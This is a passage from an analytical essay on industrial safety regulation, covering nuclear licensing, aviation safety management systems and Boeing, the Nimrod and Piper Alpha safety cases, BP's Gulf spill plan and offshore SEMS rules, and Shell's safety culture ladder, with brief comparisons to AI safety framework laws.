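The rules that the NRC finished in the autumn are mostly meant to speed up licensing. One lets companies support an application with test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have demonstrated. Companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. This seems sensible, since a working reactor is better evidence than a calculation. Another rule is meant to get most contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application, finished in about a year. Hearings used to take several years, partly because they were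 held up until the staff finished its technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that the rule leaves the safety standards unchanged.

The newest rule, which the NRC announced on 12 November 2026, is harder to assess. It narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, independent experts who advise the agency on reactor hazards. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. Experts who spend less time on routine applications may examine the difficult ones more carefully.

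But the committee exists to exercise judgement, which the Kemeny Commission wanted more of, so cutting its reviews removes more than paperwork. The new limits also require somebody to recognise in advance which issues matter. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was not novel, and the people who saw the signs did not think it was significant.

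## Safety management systems in aviation

Airlines try to catch warning signs like those at Davis-Besse with a safety management system, an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking the controls. Regulators require the system but mostly let airlines choose the controls. The new laws on AI safety frameworks take a similar approach, but airlines and their regulators have had much longer to find out whether it works.

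### How one hazard passes through the system

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, divides a safety management system into four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

Suppose a mechanic connects two hydraulic hoses the wrong way round because their fittings are identical. He notices a minute later and swaps them. The aircraft leaves on time, and nobody else knows about the mistake.

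Whether an employee reports a mistake depends largely on the airline's safety policy. In this policy, the airline names an executive accountable for safety, tells staff where to send reports, and promises not to punish honest mistakes.

In risk management, an analyst estimates how much harm a hazard could cause and how likely that harm is. Crossed hoses could make part of the wing move the wrong way in flight, which might be fatal. A test after the repair should catch the error, so the analyst might rate an accident as extremely unlikely. But when she talks to other mechanics, three say they have made the same mistake, and one admits that people sometimes skip the test when an aircraft is late. With the manufacturer's approval, the airline installs connectors of different sizes so that the wrong hose no longer fits. It chooses this over adding a warning to the manual because a tired mechanic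 may not read the warning.

Assurance means checking that the change worked. Six months later, an auditor inspects the aircraft directly and finds that a contractor abroad is still using up its old connectors. Promotion covers training and communication. The airline explains the change to mechanics at its other bases and tells the mechanic who reported the problem what came of his report, which makes him more likely to report the next one.

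An airline can also complete all these steps on paper. The analyst can rate the hazard without talking to anyone, the auditor can check that the form is signed, and managers can count how many people attended the training.

### From good practice to legal duty

In the 1970s a British committee under Lord Robens argued that companies should take responsibility for their own risks, instead of relying on inspectors to enforce detailed rules. Disasters such as the 1976 chemical release at Seveso in Italy helped spread the idea to other industries, later including offshore drilling. According to *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, regulators then combined activities that looked like good practice but had little scientific evidence behind them, partly because companies wanted to know how to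 comply.

Canada has required safety management systems at its large commercial airlines since 2005, and Australia at scheduled airlines since 2009. In 2013, ICAO combined its requirements in Annex 19 to the international treaty on civil aviation. Under the annex, governments should require these systems from airlines, air traffic services, repair companies and aircraft manufacturers, among others.

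The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued its rule for airlines in January 2015 but left out manufacturers. It had asked the industry about a manufacturer rule in 2009. Boeing replied that it expected only small benefits and preferred voluntary adoption, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Congress ordered the FAA to write a rule for manufacturers. That rule, issued in April 2024, covers companies that design and build aircraft, as well as charter, commuter and air tour operators, and gives them about three years to comply.

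The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Watchlist 2012* (2012) found that small operators such as air taxis and commuter services, which, unlike large airlines, did not yet have to adopt a safety management system, had 91% of Canada's commercial aircraft accidents and 93% of the deaths between 2002 and 2011. This is a good reason to regulate them, but poor evidence that the systems had protected large airlines, since small operators often fly in harder conditions with less equipment. The board also found that Canada's regulator did not always oversee companies effectively while they adopted the systems.

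### Why the effect on accidents is hard to measure

Thomas searched for studies that measured whether safety management systems or their components improved safety in any industry. Only 37 of the 2,009 articles he found met his criteria. Of these, 23 concerned injuries at work and 14 concerned rare catastrophes. Only three were about aviation, and the two that covered catastrophic aviation accidents relied on surveys.

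The evidence was better for injuries at work. Fifteen studies used objective measures such as injury rates, and most found some benefit. Two of them, on manufacturing and chemical companies, found significantly fewer accidents at firms with a certified system. The system may not account for all of that difference, because firms that already take safety seriously are probably more willing to seek a certificate.

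Only four studies used objective measures for rare catastrophes, and their results were inconsistent. In one, auditors scored the safety management of hazardous European plants, but the scores did not predict injuries or leaks. A study of British offshore platforms linked committed managers and health programmes to fewer accidents. An American study found only weak evidence that companies with few everyday injuries also had fewer disasters.

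Thomas concluded that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. His evidence does not justify that much confidence about airline crashes, and he wrote elsewhere in the review that even the most recent research could not adequately answer the question. Darby (2013) asked in *SMS Under the Microscope*, a Flight Safety Foundation article, whether the industry had "oversold" the idea.

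The main difficulty in measuring whether safety management systems prevent crashes is that airlines crash so rarely. Suppose airlines have one fatal accident for every five million flights, and a safety management system would halve that rate (both figures are invented). An airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one fatal accident per decade without the system and one every two decades with it. Its chance of a decade without a fatal accident is 37% without the system and 61% with it, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the system works. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need data from roughly 230 million flights with the system and as many without it. When a regulator requires every large airline to adopt a system, as the FAA did, researchers also lose their comparison group, the same problem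 they had in studying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Researchers therefore use substitutes for crash data. Some count injuries, minor incidents or unsafe acts, which are common enough to analyse but may have different causes from a crash. Preventing back injuries among baggage handlers, for example, does not necessarily make aircraft safer. Others ask employees about their own workplaces, and 18 of the 37 studies relied entirely on their answers. The same person often rated both the system and the safety it was supposed to produce, so a manager who tended to rate everything highly would make the system look effective even if it was not.

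Supporters can also explain away a bad result. Thomas cites a review of hazardous industries in which accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted safety management systems. Most practitioners still believed in "effective" systems and concluded that companies had not really adopted them. They may be right, but if a system only counts as effective when accidents fall, no evidence can disprove their belief. According to openparliament.ca, Mark Fleming, who studies safety culture, told Canadian legislators that a safety management system needs a mature safety culture to work. That claim is easier to test because researchers can measure culture separately from accidents.

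Few safety practices have much better evidence behind them than safety management systems do. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. Some parts of a safety management system, such as accident investigation, hardly need a trial, since an airline can't prevent an accident from recurring without finding out what caused it. But Thomas found no agreement on which parts matter most, and few managers would dare to drop one. He worries that as more parts are added, each will get less time and money, including any that are critical.

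### What the expert panel found at Boeing

In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing agreed to adopt a safety management system. In 2020 the FAA accepted the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft business, judging that it met the intent of Annex 19 and of the rule for airlines. Congress ordered an expert review the same year. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven staff surveys and held over 250 interviews before it reported in February 2024.

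The FAA panel agreed that Boeing's procedures matched the international and American frameworks. But many employees did not know what the safety management system was for or how it worked. The panel thought Boeing had written the documents mainly to comply with the requirements, without explaining to ordinary employees what they should do. The documents also kept changing. Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the change only as "Major Rewrite".

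Boeing had kept its older safety procedures and told staff that the new system would not disrupt them. This was reasonable, since the older procedures might have worked well, but the panel could not tell which measurements belonged to which system. Boeing had detailed instructions for using the new system to judge product safety, but none for identifying which business decisions might affect safety.

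Boeing counted how many people completed training on its safety management system but did not measure whether they learned anything. Executives had to complete the training as part of their long-term incentive programme. Product safety made up only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

Some of this confusion may have been harmless, because an employee can do careful work without knowing the official name for it. But employees were also unsure which reporting channel to use and when, which could keep a hazard from reaching the safety management system. The panel relied mostly on interviews, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees beforehand.

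Boeing's problem resembles decoupling, though the company does not seem to have been merely pretending. It made the training more practical each year, and the panel praised a programme in which employees taught the principles to colleagues. But staff at every level doubted that the system would last.

The FAA had accepted Boeing's safety management system more than three years before the review panel reported. The FAA had compared the system with the standards, whereas the panel examined whether people understood and used it. The panel also doubted that the FAA could oversee such systems effectively and recommended better training for the FAA's engineers and inspectors. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

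### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The crew could not get to the burning compartment, which had no fire suppression system.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated the accident for the government, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. Regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002, and work on the Nimrod's ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

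The executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how all three failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that later destroyed XV230 was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and it did not disclose how many hazards remained.

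The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later told the inquest that they had graded an explosion there as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

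The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have challenged that rating. But in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

The people preparing the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence because much of it came from conditions that no longer applied. The permanent mid-air refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had been using them much more heavily since the late 1990s.

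The assumption also changed what people looked for. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that they collected old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways it was unsafe. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The safety case was still unfinished, but nobody considered what the rupture meant for it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Nancy Leveson, a prominent safety engineer, has criticised safety cases in general for encouraging this kind of confirmation bias.

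Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The armed forces and their regulator would write these documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The documents would be short, easy to understand, and proportionate to the danger. The writers would argue that the risks were under control, without claiming that the aircraft was safe, and would identify where more work was needed. Haddon-Cave also recommended an independent military airworthiness authority, which the government agreed to create, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

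Renaming safety cases "risk cases" probably matters least, because a careless team can write a bad risk case too. Bringing the work in-house should help more, since people who use the aircraft are more likely to notice when a document is wrong. But they may also share the belief that the aircraft is safe anyway, so somebody still has to challenge them. The Nimrod team had an independent adviser to do this, but the adviser had not read the reports.

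Haddon-Cave also acknowledged that many of his criticisms were not new. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard that companies relied on consultants to write safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened on the railway.

### Confidential reporting and protection from punishment

Only the mechanic who crossed the hoses knows about the mistake. Auditors won't find it in the airline's records, so the airline depends on him to report it. If he expects to lose his job or licence, he will probably keep quiet, and the analyst will rate the hazard without knowing how often the mistake happens.

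NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. This gives people a reason to report errors the FAA might otherwise never hear about.

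The protection for voluntary reports does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. The FAA still gives up some penalties, which may be hard to accept when a mistake was serious. Without the protection, however, mistakes usually go unreported, as weak financial controls often did under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people differ widely in how much they report.

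Companies can run similar schemes with their unions and the FAA. The FAA panel noted that confidential reporting without punishment had given other companies useful information for their safety management systems. Boeing had such an agreement with a machinists' union in Washington state, but not at every site.

Boeing's reporting portal, Speak Up, was confidential, but employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous. A manager who set someone's pay and promotions could also investigate that person's report, and some employees hesitated to report concerns because they feared retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf to make them more independent. The panel thought this had helped, but managers could still punish these employees through their pay or furlough ranking.

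Most employees preferred to report concerns to their own manager. That can work well when the manager is good, but the panel found that these reports did not consistently reach the safety management system. A manager who hears about the crossed hoses might warn the night shift and think the problem is solved, while mechanics at every other base keep using the same fittings.

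## Safety plans in offshore drilling

After its worst offshore disaster, the Piper Alpha platform explosion in 1988, Britain required oil companies to write a safety case for each installation and get a specialist regulator to accept it. The United States relied on technical rules and a voluntary safety programme until its own worst offshore disaster, the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. It then required companies to adopt safety management systems much like those at airlines, but no regulator had to accept them.

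### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Flammable liquid leaked and exploded. Pipelines connecting the platform to its neighbours then ruptured and fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 men within two hours, and 61 survived, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*.

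The second shift should have learned about the valve from the platform's permit system, but the system worked badly. Roderick Allison, who later ran Britain's offshore safety regulator, added that managers had never systematically assessed whether an explosion could break the pipes carrying gas to the platform. The law had not required them to, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching the World U.K. safety cases*. Instead, inspectors had enforced the same rigid rules on every installation.

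Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The first was to require a safety case for every installation. The government also moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to a new specialist division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

British regulations that took effect in 1993 require a company to identify what could cause a major accident, explain its controls, and show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a fire wall would cost £3 million and prevent harm worth £2 million (both figures are invented), an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but the operator would probably still have to build it.

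Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case. By accepting one, HSE judges that the measures in it should be good enough if the company carries them out. The company remains responsible for safety, and inspectors can later check whether it follows its safety case.

### What the first safety cases changed

Companies submitted all but one of the first 215 safety cases on time, and the last arrived a day late, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. HSE reviewed them and by March 1995 had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might have prevented it. Companies responded by installing or modifying equipment, redoing risk assessments and improving fire protection on escape routes.

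These figures come from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which also estimated the effect on risk. Data in the safety cases for 13 installations implied that planned improvements would cut total deaths across them from about four a year to 1.19, a fall of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction.

The estimate has weaknesses. It is a calculation rather than a count of accidents, it relies on figures from companies that wanted HSE's acceptance, and HSE was evaluating its own regime. Companies would also have made some of the improvements anyway. They spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion on safety after Piper Alpha, and researchers at Aberdeen University attributed only about half of that to the safety case regulations.

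The researchers also interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the others mainly credited Cullen's report. The two influences are hard to separate, because companies that read the report knew safety cases were coming. One manager said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles".

Workers were less involved in safety cases. In a survey of 1,102 people travelling to offshore jobs, 72% said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than a fifth wrongly thought HSE wrote the safety cases, and 19% of the workers' own safety representatives seemed not to know that managers had to consult them. A decade later, the Nimrod's safety case also involved workers too little.

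### Consultants, paperwork and self-regulation

Many managers complained about bureaucracy, and some sceptics thought the regime had produced a lot of paperwork and no real improvement in safety. Drilling companies said the regulations were designed for production platforms, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for identical installations. Most companies had hired consultants to calculate the risks, but managers sometimes distrusted the results and workers struggled to understand them.

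HSE replied that a company prepares more carefully when it knows an expert will question its work. Peter Wilkinson, an offshore safety specialist, similarly thinks that preparing the safety case is one of its main benefits, because the company has to look for hazards and review its design. If he is right, a company that leaves the work to consultants loses much of the benefit. By 1995, many companies had begun to bring risk analysis in-house, partly because their own analysts understood the installation and would still be there when questions came up. The complaint persisted, however. At a conference 30 years after Piper Alpha, two consultants were still asking how to make safety cases more relevant (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

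Other critics think the regime asks too little of companies. When the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended a similar approach for the US, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* called it essentially self-regulation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, disagrees because the regulator can reject a safety case and hold the company to what it wrote. Ian Whewell, who used to run HSE's offshore division, describes a safety case as a series of claims and thinks the regime's strength lies in competent regulators testing them. Without such regulators, the regime would probably amount to the self-regulation its critics describe.

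### Leaks and injuries in the North Sea

Leaks of oil and gas are a useful measure of offshore safety because they are much more common than disasters and can cause them. Unvalidated HSE figures in OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), published by the industry's trade association, show the following:

| Severity of leak | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 65 | 48 |
| Significant | 27 | 19 |
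| Major | 0 | 0 |

A fall of about a quarter in one year is encouraging, but 2024 was worse than the years before it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the trade association had called 2022 the safest year on record to work offshore, with dangerous process failures at a record low.

Leak counts are harder to compare over longer periods because they can fall when old platforms close and because HSE has changed how it classifies leaks. According to minutes of a May 2025 meeting (HSE, 2025), some significant gas leaks in 2024 received a lower rating because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate. That may be sensible, but it makes the absence of major leaks less informative. Injury rates are also a weak guide to disasters, as they are in aviation.

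HSE's inspection findings are less encouraging. In 2018 HSE warned companies that safety performance was stagnating. In December 2025 it said that one of the main causes of leaks was failure to isolate equipment properly, which means sealing it off before someone works on it. In The Chemical Engineer's *HSE highlights 'inadequate' offshore isolation practices*, HSE inspector Scott Templeton said the trouble was that "people are not following" the written procedures, rather than the procedures themselves.

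This is decoupling, in the same kind of work that went wrong on Piper Alpha, and an accepted safety case did not prevent it. But HSE found the problem because its inspectors looked at what people did, and the regulator has taken significant enforcement action in recent years.

### BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico

American companies also had to write plans before 2010. BP's regional oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico was 582 pages long. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reported that the plan included walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the local wildlife, though none of them lives near the Gulf. The plan's wildlife expert had died in 2005, four years before BP last revised it, and several phone numbers were wrong.

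BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) carries the copyright notice of a contractor, The Response Group. According to a news report republished by the Society of Environmental Journalists, the same small Texas subcontractor wrote the spill plans of five large oil companies. Three of the plans listed the same dead expert, and four mentioned walruses, probably because someone had reused text written for colder waters.

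The mention of walruses did no harm in itself. More seriously, the plan contained no method for dealing with a deepwater blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas from a well, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* by PEER, a campaign group for public employees. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that Transocean was operating for BP, had such a blowout at the Macondo well. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the Gulf for almost three months.

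PEER suspected that no regulator had seriously read the plan. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which approved it, had several reasons not to examine it closely. It collected revenue from the wells it regulated and lacked staff and technical expertise, according to presidential commission findings quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. It had also exempted some Gulf projects, including BP's, from filing a specific blowout plan because it considered some requirements impractical.

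BP's plan also looked complete. A reviewer who checked only for a wildlife section would have found one, and the plan would have looked normal next to the other companies' plans. A reviewer had to read the list of animals and think about which ones live in the Gulf to notice that walruses didn't belong there.

### American rules after the Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated US offshore drilling, first proposed regulating safety management in 1991. Some companies asked it to wait for a voluntary industry standard, and it did. In September 2009, seven months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, MMS was still considering a mandatory programme. That month the Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group that included BP, compared the proposal to a hurricane in comments to the agency: "Both are disruptive to operations and are costly to recover from!"

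The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) recounts this history and shows how slowly technical rules can change. In a 2000 safety alert, MMS called a backup system for activating blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, an "essential component" of a rig's emergency equipment, but it could not enforce the alert. The rules also did not require a negative-pressure test, which shows whether a well is properly sealed. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon ran one anyway but misread the result.

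In October 2010 the government made the voluntary standard compulsory through a rule on Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS). A 2013 revision gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work and required companies to use accredited outside auditors. By then a new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), had taken over safety, and other offices handled leasing and revenue.

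The Chemical Safety Board doubts that the SEMS rule would have prevented the Macondo blowout, because BP and Transocean already had management systems that would have satisfied it. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, fluid entered the well and the crew was slow to react. Transocean recognised that the crew needed to get better at spotting hazards, but BP's investigation led only to technical recommendations. Slow reactions then contributed to the blowout. The rule requires a company to investigate, identify causes and plan corrections, and the board thinks BP had done enough to comply.

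BSEE's review of the first audits, which covered 2011 to 2013, found that the rule had prompted a number of companies to create their first formal safety management system. Large companies like BP mostly matched their existing policies to the headings in the rule. Many companies concentrated on compliance rather than using the system to manage their risks. Some audit reports were "nothing more than a completed checklist", so BSEE could learn little from them about whether the systems worked.

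In a 2012 report on how to evaluate SEMS, the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies, had warned BSEE that penalising companies for incomplete checklists would probably encourage a culture of compliance and discourage a culture of safety. It wanted BSEE to judge attitudes and actions more than documents. It found that auditors in well-run systems elsewhere watched people work, interviewed workers and managers, and looked for evidence that the company had corrected earlier faults.

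Outside auditors were not fully independent either. In 2016, the industry sponsored the only body that BSEE had approved to accredit them. The audit firm DNV GL refused to audit facilities that were not operating, but had heard that other firms did. The rule also applied only to the company holding the lease, although MMS had estimated that contractors made up 80% of the offshore workforce. In Britain, by contrast, the owner of a mobile drilling rig has to write its own safety case.

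### Expert challenge and the power to stop work

BSEE's director said in 2012 that the agency chose not to review and approve companies' safety systems because it did not want the industry to rely on the government to manage safety. Norway's regulator has a similar worry and does not formally accept safety documents before drilling starts, but its staff routinely read them and discuss with companies how the systems work in practice. Acceptance before operation therefore seems useful but not essential. It gives the regulator leverage because a company can't start earning money until it has answered the regulator's questions, but the regulator still needs people who understand drilling to ask them.

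The duty to keep reducing risk also gives British and Norwegian regulators more to enforce. A British inspector can ask why a company has not taken another practicable precaution, and the company has to justify its decision. The SEMS rule requires companies to "manage" hazards without specifying how far they must reduce them. If BSEE wants better technology than its rules require, it has to show that the benefits outweigh the costs.

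Workers also have more power in Britain and Norway than in the United States. An American worker can stop a dangerous job, but a person chosen by management decides when it restarts. In Britain, if two elected safety representatives report an imminent danger, the installation's manager must inform HSE, which can prohibit the work until the company has dealt with the danger. A Norwegian representative can halt the work until an inspector decides. At HSE's May 2025 meeting, however, a British union reported maintenance backlogs and workers who were still afraid to raise concerns.

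Offshore disasters, like airline crashes, are too rare for a simple comparison of the British and American systems. The best evidence is that questions from the British regulator, HSE, led companies to change equipment before an accident, while early audits by the American regulator, BSEE, often produced only a checklist.

### The American rule since 2025

BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published in July, included a plan to update the SEMS rule. BSEE wanted to move the rule from the 2004 to the 2019 edition of the industry standard, add cybersecurity and revise the audit requirements. But the government was also proposing that every future offshore rule of this kind expire after five years unless officials renewed it, so a stronger SEMS rule could lapse without anyone deciding to repeal it.

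The technical rules have also changed repeatedly. The government issued a major well control rule in 2016, loosened it in 2019 and revised it again in 2023. In February 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) proposed another revision.

BSEE's 2025 agenda also included an update to the rule on oil spill response plans. The government had last substantially changed that rule 28 years earlier, long before it approved BP's spill response plan for the Gulf, which covered protecting walruses even though none live there.

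## Shell's safety culture ladder and its rule-driven middle stage

After the Piper Alpha disaster, oil companies built safety management systems and wrote safety cases to defend them. Shell did so more willingly than some of its competitors, but its staff could still run such a system mechanically. Researchers working with the company described safety culture, roughly how people in an organisation think about safety and act on it, as a ladder with five stages. Following procedures and collecting data is only the middle stage. If the ladder is right, a law requiring safety plans could lift careless companies to the middle stage but no further.

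### From three types of organisation to five stages

The American sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information, which he considered the most critical issue for safety (Curti, Gallo and colleagues, *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, 2025). In a pathological organisation, people hide bad news and punish whoever brings it. In a bureaucratic one, people tolerate whoever brings bad news but may ignore what they report, and each department looks after its own responsibilities. In a generative one, people look for bad news and train others to report it.

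James Reason, a British psychologist, said that a good safety culture requires managers and staff to know what is really happening, report their own mistakes, and trust the organisation to treat them fairly. It also requires the organisation to rely less on hierarchy when the situation calls for it, and to learn from what it finds.

The five-stage version comes from *Safety Management and Safety Culture* (2001) by Patrick Hudson, a researcher at Leiden University. He renamed the bureaucratic type "calculative" because such companies use risk estimates and cost-benefit analysis to justify safety. He and his colleagues also added a reactive stage below it and a proactive stage above it.

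Suppose a steel clamp falls 20 metres from a drilling derrick and lands beside a worker, who is unhurt and tells his supervisor. The example is invented, but the responses below follow the descriptions in an earlier paper by Hudson, *Safety Culture*, and in the Energy Institute's *What is safety culture?*

- Pathological: The supervisor tells the worker to keep quiet, because a report might stop the drilling. Managers mainly care about not getting caught.
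- Reactive: Managers tell the crew to be more careful and do little else, since nobody was hurt. If the clamp had killed someone, they would have launched a big safety campaign and probably blamed whoever fitted it.
- Calculative: The safety department gives the report a number and a risk score, then adds it to a monthly graph. It also adds a line to a procedure, which the crew reads once. Nobody climbs the derrick to find out why the clamp came loose, and the worker hears nothing more.
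- Proactive: A manager goes up the derrick with the crew, asks what else could fall and gets it fixed. The worker hears what changed.
- Generative: The crew stops work and secures the other clamps without waiting for permission. Managers hear about it because they talk to the crew all the time, and they would worry if such reports stopped coming.

### From interviews to a toolkit

In 2006, Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson published a fuller version of the ladder. They used earlier research and interviews with oil and gas managers to describe how a company at each stage handles matters such as audits, accident investigations and contractors. In *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (2006), they also studied how employees saw the ladder.

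Interviews are a sensible way to learn what experienced people know about good and bad companies. But they can't establish that companies move up from one stage to the next, because nobody followed the companies over time.

The ladder became part of Hearts and Minds, a Shell programme to change how employees think about safety. Holstvoogd, van der Graaf and colleagues wrote in *Hearts and Minds Programmes the Road Map to Improved HSE Culture* (2006) that Shell had historically improved safety through technology and management systems, and was now turning to behaviour and culture. The Energy Institute now offers the programme as booklets, presentations and videos. Staff use them to judge which stage their organisation has reached, then work on problems such as poor supervision or badly written procedures.

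Some companies also use a card-sorting exercise from the programme to assess their culture. Steijn (2024) notes that the programme was not originally meant for assessment, and that companies using such tools rarely provide rigorous evidence of their effects.

### The case for rule-driven safety

Hudson thinks a company can't skip the calculative stage, because a proactive company still needs the procedures, hazard lists and audits acquired there. He also thinks a regulator can force a company into this stage. Employees may not believe in the procedures at first, but the procedures make them pay attention to safety, and they can come to believe in them later.

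This is probably the best argument for the new AI laws. It holds even if the law doesn't make anyone care about safety, as long as the law gives people who might come to care something they can use. It also suggests that the law would help most at the companies that take safety least seriously.

Shell's injury record gives the argument some support. Before 1985 the company lost working time to injuries about as often as the rest of the industry. Its record improved markedly in 1986, after it adopted eleven principles of safety management, and the whole industry improved after 1989 as management systems spread. Hudson accepts that these figures do not prove the systems caused the improvement.

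The figures also show a weakness of the calculative stage. At one company, much of the fall in lost-time injuries came from giving injured workers lighter duties so that they did not miss a day. This may have been good for some of them, but it made the work look safer than it was.

### Why companies get stuck

The calculative stage is comfortable for managers because they can see graphs and completed audits, and can give a thick file to any outsider who asks about safety. The company may even have an impressive safety record. Hudson warns that success is dangerous for a company trying to move up the ladder, because managers conclude that they have solved the problem and turn to something else.

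The next stages are also harder to copy. Calculative companies are similar enough that a manager can borrow procedures from a competitor or buy them from a consultant, but a generative company organises itself around its own work, so no two are quite the same. Hudson expects large companies to become heavily bureaucratic unless they actively resist it, while small ones have a better chance of getting past the calculative stage.

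Regulators can help keep companies at the rule-driven middle stage. In Hudson's account, they are useful at the lower stages but become an obstacle later, because the law may require specialised safety staff and extensive management systems that an advanced company would like to cut back. Regulators may also discourage a promising experiment because it departs from the letter of the rules.

He would prefer regulators to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them, as Britain does offshore. He would also have regulators judge companies by how high they aim and how hard they try. A company that met a low standard might then attract more attention than one that narrowly missed a very high one. SB 53 comes close to the opposite, since a lab that promises more in its safety framework has more promises it could break. But effort is hard for a regulator to judge, and a company can fake it.

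Hudson also approves of regulators who audit advanced companies less often, reasoning that these companies constantly check themselves. This looks risky. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected Davis-Besse less because it thought the owner performed well, and the hole in the reactor lid went unnoticed.

A company with good paperwork may not have reached the middle of the ladder, though both sides of this argument assume it has. The Energy Institute's definitions describe people in a pathological organisation as driven only by regulatory compliance or the fear of getting caught. Such a company might produce the same safety plan as a calculative one if the law demanded it. The two would differ in what they did when the plan got in the way of production, and a regulator who only read the plan would miss that.

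### Whether higher stages mean fewer accidents

Reason (1997) thought culture had a large effect on accidents. In 1995, passengers on the most dangerous airlines were 42 times as likely to be in a fatal accident as passengers on the safest, although airlines flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributed most of the gap to safety culture, but he inferred this from its size and acknowledged that airlines and countries also differ in resources.

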